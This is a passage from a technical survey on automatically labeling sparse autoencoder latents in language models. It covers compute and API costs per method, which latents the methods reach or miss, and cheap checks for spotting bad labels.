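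There is also little reason to expect an explainer trained only to imitate labels to write much better ones. In layer 15 of Llama, preference training raised SAEExplainer's input score by more than 20 points, to 68.0%, so the explainer must have scored below 48% after the first stage. The Neuronpedia labels it had learned from scored 49.0%. Li and colleagues' explainer beat its training labels on simulation by only about two points. Like an adapter, a fine-tuned explainer also learns the habits that its training labels share, such as describing only what triggers a latent.

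Meng and colleagues note that the training labels don't have to come from Neuronpedia. They could instead come from agents that test their labels, such as DAFI, which describes both what triggers a latent and what effect it has, but costs much more per latent. If 1,500 good pairs are really enough to teach most of the task, a small training set of these descriptions might be affordable. An explainer trained on it could learn to describe what a latent does as well as when it fires.

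## What does each method cost for a dictionary of a million latents?

When researchers label a million latents from activating text, nearly all the cost comes from processing that text with the explainer model. Running the corpus through the model being studied accounts for less than a thousandth of the cost. Labeling from promoted tokens is cheaper, mainly because the explainer has less text to process. Self-explanation is far cheaper still because it needs no separate explainer, but researchers lose much of that saving if they generate and test several descriptions of each latent. With any of these methods, checking a label thoroughly usually costs more than generating it.

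### Shared costs and repeated costs

The total cost for a dictionary of $m$ latents has four parts:

$$C = C_{\text{corpus}} + m\,(c_{\text{subject}} + c_{\text{explainer}} + c_{\text{check}})$$

$C_{\text{corpus}}$ is the cost of the corpus run, which is done only once because it covers every latent. The other three costs recur for each latent: any extra computation by the subject model (the model the latents come from), such as a run with the latent held at a high value; the explainer's reading and writing; and the check on the label.

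People can disagree about whether collecting activating text takes a lot of computing because the answer depends on how many latents they are explaining. The corpus run accounts for almost all the computing for ten latents, but each latent's share of it is tiny for a million. At that scale, every extra second spent per latent would add more than eleven days of computing.

### The published compute figures

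Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated how many arithmetic operations each method needs to describe every MLP neuron in three Gemma 2 models. They assumed the activating text came from Neuronpedia's sample of 3.2 million tokens. The last column below is reconstructed from the model's dimensions and isn't in their paper.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | 2B, rebuilt for all neurons |
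|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Vocabulary projection | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Token change | 9.9 × 10¹³ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ |

Token change takes the least compute of any method according to the published figures, but its figure appears to cover only a single neuron. Gur-Arieh and colleagues count six operations per non-embedding parameter per token. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.02 billion non-embedding parameters, so each token takes $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ operations. Multiplying this by the number of tokens in the sample gives $3.9 \times 10^{16}$, the published figure.

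The projection figure also covers every neuron in the model. Multiplying one vector of 2,304 entries by an output matrix with 256,000 rows takes about $1.2 \times 10^9$ operations. The model has 239,616 neurons (26 layers of 9,216), so projecting all of them takes about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations.

Dividing the token-change figure by the compute per token gives only about 8,200 tokens, enough to run 32 passages of 128 tokens once normally and once with a neuron held at a high value. The main text of the paper describes passages of 32 tokens, which would make the figure four times smaller. All neurons can share the normal run, but each needs its own run with the changed activation. With the shorter passages, those runs total 1,024 tokens for each of 239,616 neurons, or $3.0 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Token change would then take about 76 times as much compute as the corpus run, or about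 300 times as much with the longer passages.

An implementation could save some of this compute by storing the normal run and restarting from the layer where the neuron writes. That would skip about half the layers on average, but token change would still take far more compute than the corpus run. Token change has been described as needing at most two inference passes, which is correct for one latent, but the number of passes grows with the number of latents.

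The rule of six operations also comes from training, where each token needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. A forward pass alone takes about two operations per parameter, so the corpus run for Gemma 2 2B would take $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, about 46 times as many as projection instead of 139.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that the advantage over using activating text grows to seven or eight orders of magnitude with a larger sample, such as all of The Pile. But the standard pipeline needs far less text. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens, about three times Neuronpedia's sample. None of the published figures includes the explainer, which is the larger omission.

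### A million latents with a 70-billion-parameter explainer

Suppose the dictionary has a million latents from one layer of a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, and the explainer has 70 billion parameters and writes 30-token labels. For each latent, the explainer reads either 1,000 tokens of passages, somewhat less than the 40 passages of 32 tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, or 250 tokens of promoted and suppressed words. These counts exclude the instructions, which are the same for every latent, on the assumption that the explainer processes them only once.

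The explainer performs two operations per parameter for each token, or $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations. A label from passages therefore takes $1{,}030 \times 1.4 \times 10^{11} = 1.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations, and a label from promoted words takes $3.9 \times 10^{13}$.

The corpus has ten million tokens. For each one, the subject model needs about $4.0 \times 10^9$ operations and the encoder $4.6 \times 10^9$, because a million latents with 2,304 weights each amount to 2.3 billion parameters. Token change uses 32 passages of 32 tokens for each latent. Self-explanation, in which the subject model writes the description, uses 60 tokens for each latent, counting the prompt and the answer. Both methods also need the output matrix, which raises the subject model's computation to $5.2 \times 10^9$ operations per token.

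The totals are in units of $10^{18}$ operations. The hours assume a GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second.

| Method | Corpus run | Subject model, per latent | Explainer | Total | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 0.1 | – | 144.2 | 144.3 | 401 |
| Vocabulary projection | – | 0.001 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 109 |
| Token change | – | 5.3 | 39.2 | 44.5 | 124 |
| Self-explanation, 1 scale | – | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.9 |
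| Self-explanation, 6 scales | – | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | 5 |
| Self-explanation, 32 scales | – | 10.0 | – | 10.0 | 28 |

The corpus run takes about 14 minutes, or 0.06% of the cost of labeling from passages. Vocabulary projection cuts the total cost by almost three quarters, but nearly all of that saving comes from giving the explainer a shorter prompt. A pipeline that kept the corpus run and used a quarter as much text per latent would cost about as much as vocabulary projection, though its labels might be worse.

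The table unfairly favors self-explanation because a 2B model writes the descriptions instead of a 70B one, and small models are poor at this task. If the subject model also had 70 billion parameters, self-explanation at one scale would take $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, about one-seventeenth as many as labeling from passages. At 32 scales, the number Kharlapenko and colleagues used, it would take nearly twice as many as labeling from passages.

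Operation counts are also a weak guide to how long a poorly optimised system takes. Reading is more efficient than writing because a GPU can process many tokens of a prompt at once but must generate each sequence one token at a time. Pepper and colleagues measured 1,521 tokens per second for an 8B model on an A100 GPU, processing 512 sequences together. That is about a quarter of the speed the table assumes, so self-explanation may need around four times the hours shown.

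In a worse example from *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), an 8B model took over two hours to simulate activations on 11,590 sequences, and the GPU was busy for only 4.6% of that time. The software spent the rest handling token probabilities on the CPU.

### When the corpus run does matter

The corpus run makes up a larger share of the cost for small jobs. With ten million tokens and a 2B subject model, it costs as much as labeling about 280 latents. Someone who wants to understand ten latents in a new dictionary could avoid nearly all of the cost by using their decoder directions. That saving disappears if the dictionary is already on Neuronpedia, because someone else has already done the run.

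The compute for the corpus run also grows with the size of the corpus, and ten million tokens may be too few to activate the rare latents in a dictionary of a million. A billion tokens would take $8.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, still only 6% of what the explainer uses. The two become equal at about 17 billion tokens. For 300 billion, roughly the size of The Pile, the corpus run would take 18 times as many operations as the explainer.

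Which method takes the most compute depends on the explainer's size. With an 8-billion-parameter explainer, labeling from activating passages takes $16.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, token change $9.8 \times 10^{18}$ and vocabulary projection $4.5 \times 10^{18}$. Below about 3.5 billion parameters, token change takes more operations than labeling from passages, because the explainer's shorter prompt saves fewer operations than running the subject model on every latent adds. Such a small explainer would probably write worse labels, since Paulo and colleagues found that scores rise with the explainer's size.

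Images make the shared cost larger. In their supplement, Ferrando and colleagues give a formula for each stage of labeling latents in a vision encoder. For $N$ images, the shared run costs

$$N \cdot T_{\text{img}} \cdot 2\,(P_{\text{model}} + P_{\text{SAE}})$$

where $T_{\text{img}}$ is the number of tokens per image and the two $P$ terms are the parameters of the model and of the autoencoder's encoder. Writing one label then costs

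$$2P_{\text{model}}\,(T_{\text{prompt}} + k\,T_{\text{img}} + T_{\text{label}})$$

from the $k$ images that activate the latent most. Steering on a blank image has the same formula with $k = 1$ and no shared run.

Assuming the reported 4,096 tokens per image for Gemma 3, five top images and about 150 tokens of text, a label from images costs 4.9 times as much as one from steering. But Gemma 3 condenses each image to 256 tokens before its language model processes it, which would lower the ratio to about 3.5.

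By these formulas, the shared run takes more compute than writing the labels when there are more than about five images per latent, or about 41,000 images for their dictionaries of 8,192 latents. But the formula overstates the compute for the shared run because it includes the whole model. The latents are in the vision encoder, so finding the images that activate them doesn't require running the language model.

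### Prices for labels

Most researchers pay an API provider for the explainer. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives the cost of one label as

$$P_{\text{in}}\,(T_{\text{prompt}} + T_{\text{latent}}) + P_{\text{out}}\,T_{\text{out}}$$

where $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token read and written. It lists GPT-4o mini at \$0.15 per million tokens read and \$0.60 per million written. GPT-4o costs nearly 17 times as much for both.

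In July 2024, EleutherAI measured an average of 963 tokens read and 30 written per label. The formula then gives \$162 for a million latents with GPT-4o mini, close to the \$160 that EleutherAI reported. Later estimates are mostly higher. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), GPT-5.2 reads about 4,000 tokens for each latent of a cross-layer transcoder, a related kind of dictionary. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that makes 13 calls to GPT-4o mini per latent and uses about 17,000 tokens. Here are the same estimates scaled to a million latents:

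| Source and date | Explainer | Price per million latents |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | \$160 |
| Paulo and colleagues, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | \$200 |
| EleutherAI, July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | \$3,400 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery*, May 2026 | Agent with GPT-4o mini | \$6,000 |
| *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, April 2026 | GPT-5.2 | \$23,500 |

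The \$200 figure from Paulo and colleagues looks too low. Their prices for scoring imply about \$0.35 per million tokens. At that rate, 40 passages of 32 tokens per latent would cost \$443 for a million latents, not counting the instructions. The GPT-5.2 figure may include some checking as well as labeling.

Labels have become more expensive because researchers use stronger models and longer inputs. GPT-4o mini is still a cheap option, at the same price in October 2025 as in July 2024. The agent costs 34 times as much as a single call, so a single call cost about \$176 per million latents in May 2026. With a frontier model, the agent would cost up to \$125,000.

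At GPT-4o mini's prices, the million labels in the worked example would cost \$168 from passages and \$56 from promoted words. The \$112 saving is too small to be a good reason for choosing one method over the other. With GPT-4o, the labels would cost \$2,800 from passages and \$925 from promoted words, so the saving starts to matter with expensive explainers or several large dictionaries.

### Checking costs more than labeling

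According to Paulo and colleagues, a detection test with 100 passages requires a model to read about 17,000 tokens per latent, while writing the label takes about 1,000. For a million latents, the test would cost \$5,880 at their prices for Llama 70B, or about \$55,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Simulation with Llama costs \$36,000 if the model predicts all the activations in a passage at once and \$187,000 if it predicts them one at a time.

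EleutherAI's much lower price of \$125 for detection with GPT-4o mini covers only five passages per latent. A hundred would cost about \$2,500.

Reported costs show a similar pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about \$5 on labels for 540 latents and \$45 on scoring them. At the rates measured in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, judging a dictionary of only 2,048 latents would cost about \$420, or \$43 if a filter first removed most of them. An earlier estimate understated the length of the judge's output by a factor of 2.2 because it was based on clear latents, for which the judge writes little. For ambiguous latents, the output often reached the length limit. Other projections from small samples of clear latents may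 be too low for the same reason.

Detection needs activating passages, so researchers who make labels from decoder directions alone must still do the corpus run if they check the labels this way. The output score doesn't need the corpus run, but for each label the judge reads 36 steered texts of up to 25 tokens, or about 900 tokens. In the worked example, with a 70B judge, this takes $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations for a million latents, nearly as much as writing labels from passages and more than three times as much as writing them from promoted words. This doesn't include the search for suitable steering strengths.

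The generation hit rate needs no corpus either, but it can use most of the compute that self-explanation saves. Suppose the 2B model writes six descriptions of each latent and ten short conversations for each description, as in the adapter experiments. If each conversation has 50 tokens and the model writes and reads it once, the tests take $3.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations for a million latents, while the descriptions take only $1.9 \times 10^{18}$. Self-explanation with this kind of selection takes almost as much compute as having a 70B explainer label the latents from promoted words.

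Checks are becoming cheaper. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. In 2026, it cost \$0.042 per million tokens read. With 100 passages per latent, detection would cost \$580 for a million latents, about a tenth of Paulo and colleagues' estimate for Llama. With only 640 tokens per latent, it would cost about \$74 and take 40 hours. On 50 latents from GPT-2 small, Jev had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on detection, compared with 0.50 when Chen shuffled the labels. Because Jev can't write labels, it can replace the judge but not the explainer.

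A check that takes little compute may also fail to test the label. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small, the token with the strongest activation is in the centre of most activating passages. Chen found that a simple rule, answering "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, scores 0.98 on these tests without using the label, while the language models given the label score 0.84. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. The rule still scores 0.88 when the marks on non-activating passages are placed at random instead.

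Researchers who want only an average score can check a random sample of 1,000 labels. This estimates the share that pass to within about three percentage points and takes a thousandth of the work of checking a million. It doesn't show which of the other labels are wrong, so anyone who plans to steer with a particular latent still needs to check its label.

### The cost of a trained explainer

Training an adapter takes little compute compared with labeling a million latents. Pepper and colleagues report about 10 GPU-hours for a 70B model, but their list of training times gives 9 to 15 hours on three GPUs, or 27 to 45 GPU-hours. An adapter for a model of 7 to 14 billion parameters takes 4 to 6 hours on one GPU. Testing took more compute than training, about 136 GPU-hours across all their experiments compared with 50 to 80. Scoring labels for the 70B model alone took 59 GPU-hours.

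The training labels for latents already existed, so they cost nothing. Regenerating the 70B dictionary's 61,521 labels would cost about \$10 at EleutherAI's 2024 price for GPT-4o mini and \$209 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the Wikipedia topics, Claude Sonnet wrote about 840,000 descriptions for roughly \$300.

Fine-tuned explainers can need many more labels. Li and colleagues describe annotation as expensive, and the worked example supports this. Writing four million labels from passages with a 70B explainer would take $5.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, four times as many as labeling the whole million-latent dictionary with the same method. Training an 8B explainer on those labels for one pass would add only $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, assuming six operations per parameter per token and 60 tokens per example.

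About 32,000 labels gave most of the final agreement score. Producing that many takes $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, and training adds about $10^{17}$. Describing a million latents with the trained 8B model, at 60 tokens each, takes another $10^{18}$. The total, including a corpus run for the training labels, is about $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, roughly a twenty-fifth of what labeling every latent from passages requires.

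Filtering the training labels raises this figure. Meng and colleagues say their filtered labels take a lot of compute to produce. They trained on 24,000 or 48,000 pairs wherever enough candidates passed the filter, but at the middle layer of the 27B model they had enough for only 12,000. That dictionary has about 262,000 latents. If they judged all of them, fewer than one in ten passed, so the judge model had to read the passages for more than ten latents to get each usable label.

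Meng and colleagues also argue that the standard pipeline is inefficient because each new dictionary requires another corpus run and new summaries. In the worked example, the summaries cost more than a thousand times as much as the run. Most of a trained explainer's savings therefore come from replacing the large model that reads the passages.

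## Which latents do these methods reach, and which do they miss?

Methods that start from the decoder direction can produce a label for any latent, even one that never fires, because every latent has a direction. However, many of these labels are wrong. The methods do best on latents tied to particular words, and they often fail on latents that are in the middle layers, track position or grammar, or act mainly through later layers.

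A wrong label can be hard to recognise because an explainer will find a theme in almost any input. *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes latents of Mistral 7B with lists of matching vocabulary words. One list contains "judge" and "reasoning", but also "tune", "keen", "heading" and "bear". A language model summarised it as "Decision-making and evaluation of outcomes", which reads well but leaves out half the words. The standard pipeline makes similar mistakes, but it at least returns no label for a latent with no activating passages.

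### Dead latents

In some dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, up to 29% of latents are dead, meaning they never fire on Neuronpedia's text sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 of them, spread evenly over layers and over residual and MLP dictionaries. For each latent, they used 150 sentences written by Gemini to fit the token-based labels and 1,450 sequences of promoted and suppressed tokens. They counted a latent as revived if any of these prompts activated it.

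The prompts revived 491 residual latents, reported as 62%, and 85 MLP latents, reported as 9.1%. These percentages imply a total sample of about 1,726 latents. If there really were 925 of each kind, the residual share would be 53%. Of the 576 revived latents, 423 responded to a two-token prompt, made up of the beginning-of-text marker and one token from the lists, and only 70 responded to a sentence from Gemini.

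So the corpus had missed inputs that can activate these latents, but that doesn't make the latents meaningful. Because Gemma 2 has tied embeddings, the tokens at the top of a vocabulary projection are roughly those whose embeddings lie closest to the decoder direction. When the model processes one of these tokens, its residual stream contains the token's embedding. The latent is then likely to fire if its encoder and decoder directions are similar.

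A latent's promoted tokens would be good candidates for activating it even if its direction were random. Researchers often initialize each encoder row as a copy of the decoder direction, and a latent that never fires gets no gradient from the ordinary loss. It can therefore end training with two nearly identical random vectors, and its promoted tokens would still be the best candidates for activating it. This also explains why so few MLP latents revived, since their encoder rows receive only the feed-forward layer's output, which doesn't include the token's embedding.

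Repeating the experiment with random tokens would show how much the promoted tokens helped. It would also expose latents that fire on the start marker, which every prompt contains.

Latents that respond to a natural sentence are more convincing. Vocabulary projection gave one latent in layer 23 a label about gaming, players and game mechanics. A line about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and steering with it produced text about game balance and FIFA 22, so its direction clearly has something to do with games. But steering works whether or not a latent ever fires by itself, so the steered text can't show that the latent plays any part in the model's ordinary processing. The label may be good enough for steering the model towards games, but monitoring the model requires a latent that fires on real text about games. Testing this one on a larger sample of such text would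 settle whether it does.

### Rare latents

A rare latent can look dead if the sample is small. If it fires on one token in a million, it has about a 4% chance of never firing on Neuronpedia's 3.2 million tokens. If it fires on one in ten million, the chance is 73%. These figures assume that firings are independent, but firings cluster in the same documents, which makes a rare latent easier to miss.

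An explainer also needs enough passages to label a latent. The latent must fire on at least one token in 250,000 to yield 40 activations from ten million tokens. If it fires less often, the explainer gets fewer passages, perhaps all from one document, and can easily mistake the document's topic for the latent's meaning.

An advantage of vector-based methods is that the decoder direction is available however rarely the latent fires. But a rare latent also fired rarely during the autoencoder's training, so only a few examples shaped its direction, which may be noisier than most. The labels used to train explainers also come from latents with enough activating text to label, so good results on those latents don't guarantee good results on rare ones.

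### How many latents promote a recognisable word?

*Beyond Activation Patterns* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applied three tests to the vocabulary projections of latents in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and about a quarter of the latents passed all three. A latent's top ten tokens must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores must be concentrated on a few of its top 100 tokens. The cutoff for each test is the median score on that test in one layer about two thirds of the way up the model.

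The overall figure depends heavily on that choice of cutoff:

| Percentile used as the cutoff | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th (lenient) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 50th | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75th (strict) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

With median cutoffs, half the latents in the reference layer pass each test by definition. The tests have rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 with one another, so if the scores are roughly normally distributed, 26% to 31% of that layer should pass all three. The finding that about a quarter of latents pass all three is therefore mostly a result of using median cutoffs.

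The criterion is more useful for comparing layers. In the Gemma models, the share of latents that pass is high in early layers (44% in layer 5 of the 9B model), falls in the middle and rises again near the output. In Llama, it starts near zero and climbs to over 60% in the last layer. These patterns hardly change with different cutoffs.

The spelling test also excludes many latents that have a clear topic. A latent that promotes "http", "HTTP" and "https" passes easily, but one that promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" would probably fail, even though an explainer could label it without trouble.

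Liu and Deng suggest that many of the other latents work by directing attention. For each attention head in the next layer, they simulated how each latent's query would divide its attention among the keys of all the latents in the dictionary. They called a latent a query specialist if at least 95% of its attention went to ten keys in at least one head. Query specialists make up 54% of latents in Gemma 2 9B, 40% in Gemma 2 2B and 10% in Llama. Key hubs, which receive on average over a quarter of the attention from their ten strongest queries, are much rarer, at 6%, 3% and 1% in the same three models.

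These shares also depend on the cutoffs, and the simulation is unrealistic in two ways. Each latent competes with the whole dictionary, which makes it harder to qualify than on a real token, where only a small fraction of the dictionary would be active. But each direction is normalised alone, as if it were the entire residual stream, which probably makes attention look more concentrated than it is and so makes qualifying easier.

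In Gemma, latents without recognisable tokens tend to have stronger attention scores than latents with them, but the two groups' scores overlap a lot. In Llama's early layers the relation reverses, and latents that match input tokens can have stronger scores. Attention therefore explains part of what the unreadable latents do, and a latent can have both a token role and an attention role.

### WeightLens: reading triggers from the weights

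*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) introduced WeightLens, which needs no corpus or explainer to find the tokens that activate a latent. It works on transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so the transcoder's latents stand in for the layer's computation.

WeightLens processes the layers in order. For each latent, it multiplies the encoder row by the input embeddings and keeps the tokens with unusually high scores. It then looks for latents in earlier layers whose decoder directions match the encoder row unusually well, and adds the tokens already found for those latents. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token alone and discards those that don't activate the latent. The remaining tokens, with different forms of the same word merged, make up the description. The description can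 also include tokens that the latent promotes, but WeightLens has no way to check them.

The second step matters because a latent may not respond directly to a token's embedding. A latent in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "all", but the tokens whose embeddings best match its encoder row are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. WeightLens finds "all" through a layer 18 latent that detects the word and feeds into the layer 20 latent.

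The final check, which matters even more, treats an earlier latent as a match if its score is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If scores are normally distributed, about 22 of the roughly 16,000 latents in each earlier layer would pass by chance.

At least one token survived the check for 58.8% of latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. For these latents, texts written from the descriptions activated the latent about as well as texts written from activating-text labels, and often better. But the descriptions missed more of what activates the latent. For example, one latent in layer 3 fires on Python code that draws plots, and also on the word "receptor". "Receptor" activates the latent by itself, so WeightLens keeps it. "Plots" and "plotted" come from a strongly connected earlier latent, but they activate this one only when the surrounding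 code is present, so the check removes them. The resulting description is accurate about "receptor" but misses the main pattern, which is plotting code.

WeightLens fails on latents that depend on context, which are most common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Activating-text labels also score poorly on the latents for which WeightLens finds nothing, so many of these latents are hard to describe by any method. Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that WeightLens can't be applied directly to sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's latents reconstruct an existing vector, so a match between the weights of two latents doesn't correspond to a step in the model's computation.

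### Why some latents resist labels

A latent that tracks position is a simple example. It might fire on the first few tokens of every text, whatever they are, and write a signal that attention heads use to find the beginning. No word in the vocabulary means "near the start", so the list of promoted tokens will be noise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their token methods can only describe what tokens can express. Self-explanation isn't limited to single tokens, but it is likely to produce a made-up meaning for such a latent, as it did for strings of letters.

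Some grammatical latents are much easier to explain this way than others. If a latent promotes verbs ending in "-ing", the pattern is obvious from its token list. A latent in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is much harder, because the words that activate it have only one thing in common: they refer to things that the text has already mentioned or marks as known with words such as "the", "this" or "former". Golimblevskaia and colleagues found this pattern by tracing which earlier tokens contributed to the activation through attention heads, which requires activating text.

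When a latent detects one thing and promotes another, these methods label only what it promotes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B whose most promoted tokens are all forms of "hair". Steering with it does produce text about hair, but none of the tokens that activate it most are among those it promotes most. The label "hair" correctly describes the latent's effect but not its trigger. An explainer that receives only the decoder direction can at best guess the trigger from what usually accompanies such an effect. This guess should be more reliable where the encoder and decoder directions are similar. Liu and Deng found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the two in Gemma 2 9B, and much lower values in Llama.

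In early layers, projection can give a readable token list that doesn't match the latent's effect on the output. Arad and colleagues describe a layer-8 latent that fires on "primary" and whose top tokens are "primary" in various spellings. Strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-3 latent whose top tokens include "have" and "has" makes the model write "been". Token change should do better here because it runs the later layers.

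The same pattern appeared across 100 random latents from every layer of the 2B and 9B models. In the first half of each model, the top tokens tend to match the tokens that activate the latent, but holding the latent at a high value barely promotes them. In the last third, the latent does promote its top tokens, but they no longer match the tokens that activate it. In the layers between, the top tokens often describe neither what activates the latent nor what it promotes.

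Results from Meng and colleagues suggest that methods that insert the vector at its own layer have difficulty with late layers. Inserting it near the input avoids this problem but gives the early layers a vector unlike those they normally receive, especially in models like Llama, where the direction that promotes a word differs from the word's input embedding. Training can evidently overcome much of this mismatch, since trained explainers do well on Llama latents from all depths when the vectors are inserted at the embedding layer.

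Latents that work mainly through later layers, such as query specialists, may have no stable list of tokens. The weights can show which latents a query specialist attends to, and the labels of those latents might suggest the specialist's purpose. But Liu and Deng examined only the next layer's attention, and a latent can also affect heads in much later layers.

### Spotting a bad label without activating text

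A useful first check is whether the promoted tokens belong together. Liu and Deng used Llama 3 70B to classify whether a latent's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning, for latents that had passed all three of their tests or failed all three. Averaged over layers, it classified the tokens as coherent for 89% to 95% of the passing latents and as incoherent for 86% to 93% of the failing ones, depending on the model studied. The simple tests can therefore replace a language model for clear cases. The comparison leaves out latents that passed one or two tests, where mistakes are probably more common. A coherent list can also lead to a wrong label, as the "primary" latent shows.

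Wu and colleagues point out that some words score highly for almost every latent, so they also measure how specific a word $w$ is to latent $c$:

$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot v_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(e_w \cdot v_{c'})}$$

Here $e_w$ is the word's row in the output matrix, and $v_c$ is the latent's direction. If all of a latent's top words have low values, the list probably reflects common high-scoring tokens, and the label is suspect.

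Another check is whether the model really promotes the listed tokens. Arad and colleagues run the model once on "In my experience," with the latent amplified, take the listed token that ranks highest in the output, and compute

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. On a neutral prompt the listed tokens have almost no probability beforehand, so the normal run can be skipped. The score is 0.81 for the "hair" latent and 0.000005 for the "primary" latent, so it catches the misleading list that a coherence test would accept. It takes about five tokens of computation per latent, compared with 1,024 for token change.

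A cutoff of 0.01 removes about 60% of latents. A cutoff of 0.1 raised steering scores on AxBench from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31, so the check finds latents with a usable effect. Its error rate as a test of labels is unknown. It will reject a correct label if the latent's effect appears only in certain contexts, or if the label describes what triggers the latent.

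By contrast, writing text to fit the label and checking whether the latent fires rejects labels that correctly describe a latent's effect, such as "hair". For GPT-2's MLP latents, a researcher who relied on this test would discard nearly all labels derived from promoted tokens, including any that describe the effect correctly. Self-similarity is an even weaker filter, because many random directions would pass the published threshold.

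Meaningless labels pass the output score a third of the time. Requiring a label to pass three rounds, each with fresh texts and new random latents, would cut this to about 4% if the guesses were independent. They won't be fully independent, because a judge that picks one set of texts for an irrelevant reason may do so again in later rounds.
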